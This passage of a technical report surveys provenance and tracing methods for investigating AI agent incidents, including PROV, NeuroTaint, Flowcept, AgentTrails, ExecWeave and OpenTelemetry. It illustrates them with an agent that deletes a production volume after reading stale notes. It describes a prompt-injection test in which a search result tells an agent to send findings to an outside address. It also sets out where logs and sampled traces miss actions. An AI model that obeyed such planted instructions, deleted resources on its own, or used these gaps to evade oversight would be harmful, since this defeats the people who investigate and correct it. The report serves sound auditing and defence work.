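which gives 445 "used" links here. If only one document led to the deletion, a backwards search returns it along with 48 other entities. Asking for every route makes the result harder to read still. A document can reach the last output directly or through any selection of the nine outputs in between, so there are 2⁹ = 512 routes from each document, and every additional call doubles the number.

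Handing work to a sub-agent reduces the direct inputs but not the ancestors. If agent A gives an order to sub-agent B, B's model call may use little more than that order, but its ancestors still include everything that was in A's context when A wrote the order.

"Used" means only that the harness supplied an item to the model. PROV distinguishes this from derivation, which also requires that the item influenced the result. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint and produced a painting, but the painting would not normally count as derived from that paint. The standard doesn't specify how to establish influence. A harness that automatically writes "wasDerivedFrom" for every item in the context records influence that it cannot observe.

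PROV's term "influence" could mislead a court, because a lawyer who found "wasInfluencedBy" in a record might reasonably take it for a finding about causes. Moreau and Missier define influence as the *capacity* to have an effect. Under Cheney and colleagues' rules, a program may conclude from "call-2 used the notes" that the notes influenced call-2, even if the model ignored them.

The rules are stricter about chains, so if call-2 informed call-3 and call-3 informed the deletion, a checker cannot conclude that call-2 informed the deletion. A long activity can pass on a result before it receives a later input, so that input need not have affected the result. If a harness records B's whole session as one activity, the record doesn't show whether B requested the deletion before or after receiving a particular message. Recording each model call separately removes this ambiguity.

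### From available to influential

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, try to narrow the candidates with NeuroTaint, a program that examines an agent's log after the run. A user lists the tools that may return untrusted content and the tools that can do damage. For each damaging call, NeuroTaint looks for content from an earlier source in the call's arguments, using four methods in turn:

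- it looks for a unique code that it attached to the source when the agent read it;
- it measures how much text the source and the arguments share;
- it compares their meanings numerically, to catch paraphrases;
- it repeats that comparison with small pieces of the source, since one harmful paragraph can get lost in a long page.

This would work well for Dana's run, because the name vol-7 appears in the notes, A's order and B's request. If the name appears nowhere else in A's context, A very probably took it from the notes. With the first method, the added code becomes part of what the model reads, which is a drawback for an investigator.

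Text can also change an action without appearing in it. In one of Cai and colleagues' tests, a search result contains an instruction to send the agent's findings to an outside address before running any code. The agent calls a different tool because of this instruction, but the findings contain none of its text. When NeuroTaint finds no matching text, it replaces the source with neutral text such as "No relevant information found" and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. The model also gives a confidence score, but Cai and colleagues warn that it is not a calibrated probability.

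The NeuroTaint evaluation used 400 scenarios, half of them designed so that a source reached or influenced a damaging call. NeuroTaint caught 187 of these 200 cases and raised about 16 false alarms, for a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935. Its combined score, F1, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES, an existing tool that treats a path from source to damaging call as strong evidence. This suggests that a source's availability to a call is a poor guide to whether it influenced the call. The analysis added an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution.

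These figures come from a benchmark that Cai and colleagues built themselves. They labelled each scenario by what they had designed it to do, so the score measures agreement with the design, which may differ from what caused the agent's behaviour in a given run. The source mattered in half the scenarios, but in the example with 49 ancestors, perhaps only one did. If the false-alarm rate of about 8% also applied there, NeuroTaint would wrongly flag about four of the other 48. The flagged documents would be a useful shortlist, but a flag would be weak evidence against any one document.

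Re-running the agent with a source removed, as Anthropic did with its incidents, is a more direct test. But testing all 49 candidates with 20 forks each, plus 20 unedited forks, would take 1,000 forks. An investigator could use text matching to choose a few candidates and test only those. Removing one source at a time can also miss a cause. If an old support ticket had also listed vol-7 under staging, A might still have ordered the deletion with either document removed, and the investigator could wrongly conclude that neither was a cause. The investigator would have to remove both at once.

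### What the 2026 survey keeps, strengthens and adds

In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and proposed nine relations for agents. Three come from PROV unchanged, four give a PROV relation a stronger meaning, and two are new.

| Relation | Nearest PROV relation | Meaning for an agent | How an investigator obtains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | used | The harness supplied an item to a step | From the log |
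| Generate | wasGeneratedBy | A step produced an item | From the log |
| Derive | wasDerivedFrom | One text is a transformation of another | By comparing them, or from the agent's own statement |
| Depend-on | used (stronger) | Without the item, the step would have gone differently | By re-running or a similar test |
| Trigger | wasInformedBy (stronger) | Without the item, the step would not have happened | From the log if the harness started the step automatically, otherwise by a test |
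| Update | wasRevisionOf (stronger) | A new version replaced the old one in the same place | From the log if the store keeps versions, otherwise by matching |
| Invalidate | wasInvalidatedBy (changed) | Later evidence made a claim or plan unusable, though its record remains | By judgment, or from the agent's own statement |
| Support | None | The evidence, taken as true, justifies a claim or action | By judgment, or from the agent's own statement |
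| Contradict | None | Two items cannot both be true | By judgment, or from the agent's own statement |

Support and Contradict are new because PROV records how things came about and doesn't compare what they mean. They let an investigator separate the cause of an action from its justification. For example, a model may act on a tool result that doesn't justify the action. The record would then have Use and Depend-on but not Support.

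In Dana's run, the stale line supports A's claim that vol-7 belonged to staging, since the test takes the evidence as true. The hosting service's records contradict the line, and they also invalidate A's claim if the investigator obtains them afterwards and treats them as at least as authoritative as the notes. It is harder to decide whether the line supports the *deletion*. One investigator might accept a line in a notes file as enough, while another might insist on a check with the hosting service, and their answers would affect how careless A appears. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, annotators must set the threshold for support in advance.

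Only Use and Generate always come directly from the log, though Trigger and Update sometimes do. The other five, even Derive, which comes from PROV, are either conclusions that somebody reaches by testing, comparing or judging, or the agent's statements about itself. More detailed logging would not turn them into recorded facts. Wang and colleagues therefore label every link as recorded, inferred or declared.

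Their version of Derive is also less faithful to PROV than they suggest. They make it transitive, so if a summary derives from a report and a memo derives from the summary, the memo derives from the report. Cheney and colleagues have no such rule. After several rounds of summarising, the last document may contain nothing from the first, so an investigator should compare the first and last documents in a long chain.

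PROV can keep records and judgments separate by using bundles. A bundle is a named set of statements that has its own provenance. The harness's "used" and "wasGeneratedBy" statements could go in one bundle, attributed to the harness, and an investigator's conclusions in another, attributed to the investigator. An expert for the other side could add a third without altering either. The validity check handles each bundle separately, so it would not report conflicts between the investigator's and the expert's conclusions, and a person would have to find them.

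### Size, query cost and adoption

Provenance graphs can be small and quick to search, at least for a small agent. *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*, by Aryan and Ekaputra, reports measurements from 15 runs of a small coding agent that repaired failing tests in a small Python project. The graphs were stored as triples, which are single statements that link two items or give an item a property. One file held 300 triples, and another held 2,058 in 157 kilobytes. The median query took about 13 milliseconds to explain a sequence of actions or to find later actions on the same file, and 31 milliseconds to explain why the agent's rules had blocked an action.

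These times are short, but the graphs are tiny, and Aryan and Ekaputra have not yet tested whether the answers are accurate or help developers. Storage size, at least, seems manageable. A run with 40 documents and 100 model calls would have 8,950 "used" links, which would take up roughly 0.7 megabytes at their average of about 76 bytes per triple. That is small beside the text of the contexts. A harness could reduce the number of links by recording each context as a collection that consists of the previous context and one new item. For the 10-call example, this takes 68 links instead of 445, and the last output can still be traced to the same documents and outputs. A query that lists each ancestor once also stays manageable, but one that lists every route takes much more computation.

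Wang and colleagues propose a smaller view of the graph that keeps only support, contradiction, invalidation and derivation links. In their worked example, it retains 7 of 20 links and adds four "candidate" links, which mark content that could have contributed to a claim but that nobody has yet judged. If the tenth output in the earlier example were a final answer, and nobody had judged any of its sources, all 49 ancestors would get candidate links, which would correctly mark their contribution as uncertain but would not narrow down which ones contributed.

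A record can also follow PROV's syntax without using its terms as PROV defines them. Aryan and Ekaputra link each action to the one before it with "wasInformedBy", even though in PROV that relation means the second activity used something from the first. Their published excerpt names the run where PROV expects a responsible party, so an investigator could not learn from it who was responsible for an action. A validity check would not catch this, because PROV allows an activity to be a PROV agent too.

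Low adoption may be the bigger obstacle. Aryan and Ekaputra give no figures, but they write that developers usually keep text or JSON logs and search them with general-purpose tools. Developers don't each have to invent new terms, because extensions such as PROV-AGENT already cover tool calls and model reasoning steps. They can also keep their existing logs, because Moreau and Missier intended systems to export their own records into PROV. One log line often holds a tool call, its arguments and its result, so the conversion has to split it into an activity for the call and separate entities for the arguments and result.

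For an investigation, it is therefore probably enough to keep an event log with the full contexts and build the PROV graph from it after an incident. Keeping only a PROV graph of identifiers and links would not be enough, because nobody could recover the text that A had read from it.

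## PROV-AGENT and Flowcept: workflow provenance extended to agents

Scientists recorded provenance automatically long before AI agents, because a published result may depend on hundreds of computing steps that nobody watched. A scientific workflow is a program that runs a series of other programs, passing the output of each to the next. To check a result, a reader may need to know the input data, the code version, the parameters and the machine used. PROV-AGENT extends this record to workflows in which an AI agent makes some of the decisions, and an open-source system called Flowcept writes the record while the workflow runs.

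### What workflow systems record

*Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the plan of a workflow from the record of one execution. The plan lists the steps and the data and software each needs. The execution record shows the actual parameter values, the outputs, the time taken and whether the run succeeded. An investigator can compare the two to find where a run departed from its plan. This comparison is rarely possible with an agent, because the model chooses each step during the run.

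Several models extend PROV for workflows, such as ProvONE, which represents plans and executions. But typically only one workflow system supported each model, so records from different systems were hard to compare. Leo and colleagues designed Workflow Run RO-Crate to fix this, and six workflow systems have implemented it. It packages a run's inputs, outputs and code with a description of how they relate. The description can cover a few tools that somebody ran by hand, a workflow as a whole, or every step inside it.

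The record of a single step can be very detailed. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from a chemistry workflow on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. The step calculated the energy needed to break one carbon–hydrogen bond. Its record contains the two molecular fragments, the resulting energies, the machine's name, the processor load, and start and end times 57 milliseconds apart.

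A large workflow may run on many machines, and the program that schedules the steps has no access to what happens on each one. The system in *TRACEs* (2026) therefore runs a small recording program as soon as a step finishes, on the machine that ran it, and stores the record with the output. *FAST-HEP* (2026) describes a particle physics system that so far records provenance only for runs on a local machine. The paper warns that without records from each machine, differences between the machines' results can be prohibitively difficult to diagnose. Agents that hand work to sub-agents on other machines would have the same problem.

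### PROV-AGENT's classes

Many agent frameworks already log prompts and responses, but they keep them apart from the rest of the workflow. If a model's answer sets a parameter for a simulation, nothing connects the log of the answer to the record of the simulation. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, propose putting both in one graph. The group, from Oak Ridge and Argonne national laboratories, adds these classes to PROV's three basic types:

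| PROV type | PROV-AGENT class | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Campaign, Workflow, Task | A group of related workflows, one workflow, and one step in it |
| Activity | AgentTool | One execution of a tool by an AI agent |
| Activity | AIModelInvocation | One model call |
| PROV agent | AIAgent | The AI agent, alongside people and organisations |
| Entity | Prompt, ResponseData | The text sent to the model and the text it returned |
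| Entity | AIModel | The model's name, provider and settings, such as temperature |
| Entity | DomainData | Parameters, results and pointers to files |
| Entity | SchedulingData, TelemetryData | Where a step ran, and how much processor time and disk it used |

A model call uses a prompt and generates a response, which the graph attributes to the AI agent. The tool execution that relied on this call links to it through "wasInformedBy" and generates a decision. The decision belongs to the class DomainData, like the output of any ordinary step, so a simulation that uses it links to it as it would to any other data. An investigator can follow the same few relations from a sensor reading through a program, a prompt and a decision to another program's output.

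### How Flowcept writes the record

Flowcept's agent support builds on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data through programs called servers. A developer adds one line, called a decorator, above the code of each tool on the server, and Flowcept records the tool's arguments, result and timing whenever it runs. For model calls, the developer wraps the object that contacts the model provider, and the wrapper records the prompt, the response and the model's settings. Flowcept can also monitor some other software, such as the experiment tracker MLflow, without changes to the scientist's code.

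To avoid slowing the workflow, Flowcept collects these messages in memory and sends them in batches to a separate service, which converts them to a common format and stores them. A crash could destroy unsent messages, which may describe the moments an investigator cares about most.

Flowcept's database is simpler than the provenance model and at first had only two record types, Workflow and Task. A workflow record describes the whole run, and everything that happens within the run is a task. Tool executions and model calls have their own task subtypes. Prompts and responses are values in a task's "used" and "generated" fields rather than separate records. Flowcept's *Data Schemas* now lists a third record type for stored files, data sets and models.

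This simplicity makes some links ambiguous. Flowcept expresses the "wasInformedBy" link between a tool execution and a model call through an agent identifier that both records share. If an agent made ten model calls and ten tool calls, the identifier fits all 100 possible pairings, so it doesn't show which model call led to which tool call. The link's direction is also unclear, because a model call informs a tool in the PROV-AGENT paper, but a tool informs a model call in the documentation. Both happen in an agent's loop, so an investigator would need to know which one a given link represents. According to Flowcept's *Task Data Schema*, a task record can also include the task's parent and the tasks it depends on, which would show which call led to which if the software fills in those fields.

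Flowcept can also leave gaps without warning. Flowcept's *Provenance Capture Methods* documents that a decorated function runs normally but leaves no record if recording is switched off in the settings. From the database alone, an investigator could not distinguish this from a function that never ran. Developers can also configure Flowcept to omit large inputs, which saves space but might remove the document that misled an agent. Flowcept covers errors better, since it still records a function that fails, along with the error message.

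### Tracing a wrong decision through a 3D print

The PROV-AGENT paper applies the model to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge. As the printer builds a part layer by layer, sensors send data to a supercomputer, where a physics model predicts the effects of possible settings for the next layer and another program scores them. An AI agent that uses GPT-4o then chooses a setting based on the scores, its earlier decisions and guidance from users. Since each decision feeds into the next, an error in an early layer can affect the whole part.

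Souza and colleagues give five example queries:

- trace a decision back to the first input data;
- show the options the agent had at layer 2, its decision and the reasoning behind it;
- retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising decision;
- find the later activities that a decision influenced;
- find where erroneous data originated and how far they spread.

If the agent chose a bad setting at layer 2, the backward query returns the response, the prompt, the scores, the physics model's output and the sensor data. The investigator can check each stage against the one before it. If the sensor readings were wrong, the fault began there. If the readings and scores were right but the agent chose a setting with a poor score, the investigator would look at the prompt and response. These checks are easier than in most agent runs because several of the stages are ordinary programs that the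 investigator can rerun on the stored inputs. The "reasoning" in the second query is only the agent's own account, taken from the model's response.

The forward query finds everything that a decision could have affected. In a print with 1,000 layers, a query from the decision at layer 2 returns all 998 later decisions, even if the agent corrected the error at layer 3. Backward queries have a similar problem, because they return too many apparent causes. To find the layers that were actually affected, somebody would have to inspect the part or rerun the simulation with a better setting at layer 2.

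The paper demonstrates these queries but does not measure how well they work. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the queries ran on a workflow that imitated the planned one. Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary and don't report how much the recording slowed the workflow, how much storage it needed, or how often it missed a step. The example shows that the model can represent an agent's decisions alongside ordinary steps, but not that Flowcept would capture a complete record of a real print.

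### Asking questions in plain language

Souza and colleagues did test a related tool that uses a language model to translate a person's question into a database query. They wrote 20 questions about a small arithmetic workflow, along with the correct query for each. Two models, GPT and Claude, graded the answers from 0 to 1. GPT-4 averaged 0.06 with only basic instructions and 0.97 when its prompt also included example queries, a description of the data fields and guidelines such as which field to use for times.

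Each grader slightly favoured its own model, and the test was small, with only 20 questions about a toy workflow. The models made more mistakes on questions about how data and control passed between steps than on questions about where a step ran or how much memory it used. An investigator would mostly ask the first kind. Newer models would probably do better than the 2025 models.

In a live demonstration on Frontier, a chemist asked how many atoms the original molecule, ethanol, had. The tool returned 81 instead of nine because it had added up the atoms of every molecule in the database, including the pairs of fragments left by breaking each of ethanol's eight bonds (9 + 8 × 9 = 81). In another answer, it gave the right number with the wrong unit because the records had no units and the model guessed. An investigator can catch the first error by reading the query the model wrote, but the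 second is harder to detect because the record never contained the units.

### Dana's run in Flowcept

If the harness in Dana's run had used Flowcept for every model call and tool, the main task records would be:

| Task | Type | Agent | Used | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model call | A | Dana's request | Request to read notes.md |
| 2 | Tool execution | A | The name notes.md | The file's text |
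| 3 | Model call | A | Dana's request and the notes | Order to B |
| 4 | Model call | B, on a task sent by A | A's order | Request to delete vol-7 |
| 5 | Tool execution | B | The name vol-7 | Success |

Plain PROV can represent all of this, but the developer would have to decide what to call a prompt or a model call, and whether to record the model's settings. Flowcept has fields for these. Its workflow record also identifies the version of the code and, according to Flowcept's *Workflow Data Schema*, marks whether the code had uncommitted changes. If it did, an investigator who wants to fork the run knows that the committed version may not reproduce it.

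The record is weaker on authority. A task has a field for the user who triggered it, but if the harness runs as a shared service, that field may contain the service's account name instead of Dana's. The task schema has no field for permissions or approvals, so a developer would have to add them as custom data. In the PROV-AGENT paper, Flowcept creates the AI agent's identity when the MCP server starts, so if agents A and B shared a server, both might appear under one name. Wang and colleagues note that the published description of PROV-AGENT mentions no protection against later changes to the record.

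### Recovering the links afterwards

Most agents leave an ordinary log instead of a provenance graph. AgentTrails, a prototype from New York University, tries to build the graph from that log after the run. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) points out that log order can be misleading, since neighbouring tool calls may be unrelated and a call may use a result from many steps earlier.

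AgentTrails first collects anything in each tool's response that identifies an output, such as a file name, a web address or a storage identifier. If a later tool call includes one of these in its arguments, AgentTrails links the two. It then looks for weaker evidence, such as a search term or a column name that appears in an earlier response, and stores each match as a candidate. Finally, a language model reviews the draft graph and proposes changes. The software rejects any change that refers to a missing item, puts an effect before its cause or breaks the graph's format. Exact matches, candidates and the model's changes keep separate labels, so an investigator can discard the weaker ones.

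In Dana's run, AgentTrails could link the read of notes.md to the deletion because the name vol-7 appears in both the file's text and the deletion call's arguments. This path is much shorter than the one in a captured graph, which passes through two model calls and includes everything in their contexts.

The two methods tend to make opposite errors. Flowcept records every input it observes, including documents that didn't affect the model's output. AgentTrails keeps only inputs that left a recognisable trace in a later call, so it can miss an instruction that changed the agent's behaviour without its text reappearing. It can also link an input to an action because of a coincidental match. If A had read an old invoice that mentioned vol-7, AgentTrails would link the invoice to the deletion as well, even if the invoice hadn't affected A.

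Nobody yet knows how often AgentTrails makes these errors. Wu and colleagues marked the 234 correct links in ten logs by hand and call the first results promising, but they give no scores. They demonstrate AgentTrails on scientific tasks. In one, an agent calculated a property of an imaginary hydrogen atom. The graph showed how several independent quantities fed into one constant, which the agent then used in two further calculations, so a reader could check that the final answer depended on the required steps.

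AgentTrails can also combine the graphs of several runs by grouping similar tool calls. In a test with gene data, the lower-scoring runs had detours that the best run did not. An investigator could compare a harmful run with ordinary ones in the same way. If A usually asked the hosting service what a volume contained before deleting it, the combined graph would show that A skipped this step in Dana's run.

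Recovery needs nothing but a good log, so it may be the only option after an incident with an agent that nobody instrumented. But it cannot restore content that the log left out. If the log has the name notes.md but not the file's text, AgentTrails has no vol-7 to match. The log therefore has to include the content from the start, but most of the links can be added later. Wang and colleagues recommend logging each step and spending any remaining money on the ability to rerun the agent.

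### Actions outside the instrumented code

Flowcept records the inputs and outputs of functions a developer has marked. Suppose B had no deletion tool, so it wrote a script, cleanup.py, and ran it through a marked shell tool. Flowcept would record the command "python cleanup.py" and its output, but not the request the script sent to the hosting service. If B had written the script with another marked tool, an investigator could read the code but would still have to infer what it did when it ran.

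The operating system can supply some of this missing information. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) combines the agent's log with a separate record of the programs, files and network connections on the machine. Both are needed because the log does not prove that a program ran, and the system record does not identify the agent that started it. ExecWeave links a logged command to a program only if exactly one program fits within a short time window. If several fit, it makes no link, because attributing a program to the wrong agent could be worse than leaving it unattributed.

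This caution fails when the evidence is incomplete. ExecWeave's basic collector checks the machine at intervals and can miss a program that starts and finishes between two checks. If two agents each start a similar script and the collector records only one, that script looks like a unique match and ExecWeave may assign it to the wrong agent. In Wong and Chen's tests, ExecWeave did not choose between candidates it had recorded, but it made false matches when one was missing. The collector also added 62% to 409% to the running time of three test workloads, so a ten-minute job would take about 16 to 51 minutes.

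*AgentLoupe* (2026) describes a way to avoid guessing without changing the agent. Software in the operating system's kernel detects a prompt on its way to a model and creates a label for it, which then follows the files, programs and network connections that the agent touches. In Dana's run, this might connect the script's request to B, but the deletion happened on the hosting company's machines, where only that company could record it.

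Another response, which *R-LAM* (2026) uses for automated scientific workflows, is to treat any side effect missing from the trace as invalid. A scientist can then discard the result and repeat the calculation. This rule would not have helped Dana, because declaring an unrecorded deletion invalid does not restore the data.

### Use outside science

Flowcept had reached version 1.0.3 by December 2026, and its developers still describe it as research software for scientific workflows. It now has a web interface that highlights everything upstream and downstream of a chosen item, and coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code can query its records. Its *Publications* list includes two papers by users, both about scientific computing. In one, agents at Oak Ridge coordinate experiments through a shared stream of provenance records. Because an agent may act on a wrong entry, the developers have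 a practical reason to keep the records accurate.

Companies keep provenance on a large scale, but mostly for data. *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026) describes a system at Meta that tracks data through graphs with billions of nodes. The system records which process produced a table but not whether the process worked correctly. For agents, Surapani and colleagues describe the Provenance-Centric Agentic System, which records each step's dependencies at runtime and can repeat selected steps.

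PROV-AGENT's focus on prompts also leaves out some automated decisions. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) points out that a classifier or a learned substitute for a simulation can steer a workflow without a prompt or conversation. A record of such a decision would need to link the model's input and the rule applied to its output to the action that followed.

To limit the overhead of large graphs, Surapani and colleagues suggest recording full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. But a system has to classify an action's risk before the outcome is clear. In Dana's run, it would have recorded the deletion in full, but it might have classified reading notes.md as low-risk and kept only a summary that left out the line about vol-7.

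## OpenTelemetry's conventions for tracing agents

Many companies that run large online services already use distributed tracing, which follows a request through all the programs that help to answer it. They record some requests in detail and drop the rest. OpenTelemetry is the usual open standard for these records, and since 2024 its developers have been extending it to language models and agents. After an incident at an ordinary company, an investigator is therefore more likely to find a trace of the agent's run than an event log or a PROV graph.

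### Traces, spans and context

A span records one operation, such as a database query. It has a name, a start time, an end time, a status and attributes, which are named values such as the version of a program. It also has its own identifier, the identifier of its trace, and the identifier of its parent, the span of the operation that started it. Tracing software uses the parent identifiers to arrange the spans in a trace as a tree.

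The programs behind one request often run on different machines, so they have to share the trace's identifier. When one program calls another, it adds a header to the request with the trace identifier, the calling span's identifier and a flag for whether to record the trace. The receiving program creates its own spans under the calling span and passes the header on. If a program drops the header, the next one starts a new trace, and an investigator has to find another way to connect the two traces.

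The programs also need common names for their attributes. If one library stores the model name under `llm.model_name` and another under `gen_ai.request.model`, a search for either name misses the other library's calls. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions set these names. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, its generative AI group formed in April 2024 to cover calls to language models, and later added agents, tools and the evaluation of answers.

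### Spans for model calls, agents and tools

Two documents define the spans that matter most for an agent, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*:

| Span | Operation | Standard attributes | Optional content |
|---|---|---|---|
| `chat` | One model call | Provider, model, settings, token counts, reason the model stopped | System instructions, input and output messages, tool definitions |
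| `create_agent` | Setting up an agent, usually on a remote service | Agent's name, identifier and version | System instructions |
| `invoke_agent` | An agent's work on a request | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier | System instructions, input and output messages |
| `invoke_workflow` | A process that coordinates several agents | Workflow's name | Input and output messages |
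| `execute_tool` | One tool call | Tool's name and type; tool call identifier | Arguments and result |
| `retrieval` | A search of a data source | Data source's identifier | Search text; documents found |

A message consists of typed parts, such as text, a tool call or a tool result. OpenTelemetry's Python code also has a part for reasoning text, so a trace can store whatever reasoning the provider returns, which is often only a summary. The messages must be in the order the harness sent them to the model. For a retrieval, the conventions specify only each document's identifier and relevance score, so a trace may lack the document's text even if it includes all optional content.

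Developers using OpenTelemetry can leave out content such as prompts and answers, put it on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. The default is to leave it out, because it is often large and may contain personal data. OpenTelemetry suggests putting content on spans mainly for systems that are not yet in production, and recommends separate storage for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data.

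The default is sensible for the questions that developers usually use tracing to answer. The opening example in OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* is an agent that took 45 seconds over a simple question, and the developer needs to know whether the model, a slow tool or repeated attempts caused the delay. Apache Camel (2026), which makes software for connecting business systems, introduces its new tracing with questions about cost and speed. Developers can answer all of these questions from times and token counts.

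### Status in late 2026

The conventions are still under development, so names and definitions may change. Datadog (2026), a company that sells monitoring software, reports that the generative-AI part moved to its own repository in June, with version 1.42.0 of the general conventions, so that the group working on it could go at its own pace. The old documentation page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, now contains only a notice of the move.

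The group appears not to have released a stable specification in the new repository, although the website Business Tech Navigator reports that it has. OpenTelemetry's page for the repository listed no releases in June, and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release as of 21 August, with the conventions still marked "Development". The monthly summaries in Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* mention the move but no stable release up to October. The website may have mistaken the move for a release.

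An investigator needs to know which version of the conventions a program followed. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* tells developers whose code follows version 1.36 or earlier to switch to a newer version only if a user changes a setting. This keeps existing dashboards working, but two services in one company may record the model's provider under different names, `gen_ai.system` in older versions and `gen_ai.provider.name` in newer ones.

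### Dana's run as a span tree

With the default settings, the trace of Dana's run might look like this:

```
invoke_agent A
├── chat                           2,000 tokens in, 40 out
├── execute_tool read_file         no error
├── chat                           2,900 tokens in, 60 out
└── invoke_agent B
    ├── chat                       700 tokens in, 30 out
    └── execute_tool delete_volume no error
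```

An investigator can see that A read a file, called the model again and started B, which then deleted a volume. The spans also have start and end times, which OpenAI's transcripts of the Hugging Face attack lacked for individual actions. But the tree doesn't include Dana's request or the names notes.md and vol-7.

A's second model call had 900 more input tokens than the first. The model's first reply accounts for about 40 of them, so the file added about 860. The investigator can estimate the file's length from these counts, but cannot tell that one line in it was out of date.

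Other spans in the trace may fill some gaps. OpenTelemetry's general conventions record the web address a program calls, so if the hosting service includes the volume's name in the address for a deletion, the span for that web request may contain vol-7. If the service takes the name in the body of the request instead, the span will probably omit it.

### Gaps that come from the settings

If Dana's company had switched on content capture, A's second `chat` span would contain the stale line in the tool result that the harness sent to the model. B's span would contain A's order, so the investigator could also check that B never received the notes.

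Long texts may still be incomplete, because libraries may offer to truncate messages and many tracing services limit the size of an attribute. If a library kept only the first 1,000 characters of each message and the line about vol-7 came after that, the trace would show that A had read notes.md but omit the text that misled it. Each `chat` span also repeats the history before it, so storage grows as quickly as in an event log that saves every complete context.

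To save money, operators often keep only a sample of traces. In head sampling, the software decides whether to keep a trace when it begins and passes that decision on as a flag in the header, which later programs normally follow. At that point, the harness has received only Dana's request. A sampler could make a separate decision when B calls the deletion tool, but if the software had already chosen not to record the trace, the record of A reading the notes would be lost.

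In tail sampling, the software waits for the trace to finish and then applies rules to decide whether to keep it. Operators commonly keep every trace that contains an error or is unusually slow, plus a small random share of the rest. Every call in Dana's run succeeded, so its trace would be subject to the random selection, and with a 10% share it would have a 90% chance of being discarded.

An operator can add a rule that keeps every trace with a call to `delete_volume`, but this requires knowing in advance which tools are dangerous. If B deleted the volume with a script, the span would have a name like `execute_tool shell`, the same name as the spans for thousands of harmless commands. It is safer to keep the trace of every agent run in which at least one tool can change something.

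**Runs split across traces.** LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to models from many providers, has a newer, optional form of tracing that produces one trace per request, according to its *OpenTelemetry v1*. Dana's run made three model calls, so such a gateway would record three separate traces if the harness did not pass it the run's trace header.

If the gateway keeps each trace with an independent probability of 10%, the chance of keeping all three is

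0.1³ = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. The chance of keeping at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. In nearly all of those cases, the investigator would have only a fragment and might not realise that anything was missing.

The operator can prevent this by passing the header on, or by sampling on a shared conversation identifier so that related traces are kept or dropped together. Either way, a 10% sample discards the traces of 90% of runs. That may not matter for estimating average response time, but an investigator needs the record of one particular run.

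OpenTelemetry's option for separate storage could preserve the text even when sampling drops the trace. A library may let the operator supply a hook, which is code that receives the instructions, inputs and outputs of each model call. The library should run the hook whether or not it keeps the span. If the only reference to the stored text is on a dropped span, an investigator has the text but cannot tell where in the run it belongs. The hook should therefore save the trace and span identifiers with the text. OpenTelemetry has not yet specified a common way to record these references.

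### Gaps in the schema

The parent links record that A started B, but not that the order A gave B came from the notes. The file read and the start of B appear in the tree as two branches under A. The attributes for model calls and tools have no field for the earlier span that supplied an input.

An investigator can recover some of these links if the trace has full content. Each tool result in a model's input carries the identifier of the tool call that produced it, and the same identifier appears on the `execute_tool` span. A program could match the two to create PROV's "used" link between the notes and A's second model call. With content capture off, the identifier is still on the tool's span, but the model messages that also contain it are missing. A's order to B may have no such identifier even with full content, because it can reach B as an ordinary message. The investigator would then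 have to compare A's output with B's input.

The conventions identify the agent, but their attributes for agents and tools have no fields for permissions, approvals or the person who set the task. Developers can add these fields under names they choose, but that makes the data harder to compare across companies.

In June 2026, OpenTelemetry accepted a proposal that may make this easier. Datadog describes it as a way to attach an attribute to a context, so that every span created in that context inherits the attribute. A harness could attach Dana's name at the start of her run, and it would appear on every span in the run. But her name would then also appear on the deletion of vol-7, a volume she never mentioned, and a careless reader could take that as evidence that she approved the deletion. An approval needs its own record, with the exact action the person approved.

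**Context changes.** OpenTelemetry's list of standard operations does not include context compaction. If compaction removed the instruction "leave production alone", an investigator could discover this by comparing the input messages of successive model calls, but only if the trace included those messages in full.

OpenTelemetry records an error when an operation fails, so a harmful action that succeeds, such as deleting the wrong volume, is not recorded as an error. The schema is not at fault, because the harness lacked the information at the time to identify the volume as the wrong one. Software or a person can add an evaluation later, but sampling may have removed the trace by then. The conventions also do not protect a trace from later changes. That protection requires storage the agent cannot alter.

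### How tracing tools follow the conventions

A product can accept OpenTelemetry data without preserving it in the standard form. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, compared the output of more than a dozen libraries and frameworks in May. Groves works at Datadog, which competes with some of the companies compared, and calls the ranking personal, but the technical observations are specific enough for readers to check.

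OpenInference is a set of conventions from Arize, which develops the tracing tool Phoenix. It uses its own names, beginning with `llm`. Groves found that OpenInference's adapter replaces OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai` names in incoming data with its own, so another tool may not recognise the result. OpenInference's *GenAI Conformance* describes a setting that writes both sets of names. Arize donated OpenInference to OpenTelemetry in June 2026, which may eventually bring the two sets of conventions closer.

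Reasoning text has also been a problem in OpenInference. In *Guidance Needed on Reasoning Models Integration for Phoenix*, a thread on Arize's forum, a user found that the conventions had no field for it and that Phoenix showed it only in the raw data. They worked around this by recording the reasoning and the final answer as two separate assistant messages. Both are then easy to read, but an investigator who did not know about the workaround could think the model had sent its reasoning to the user.

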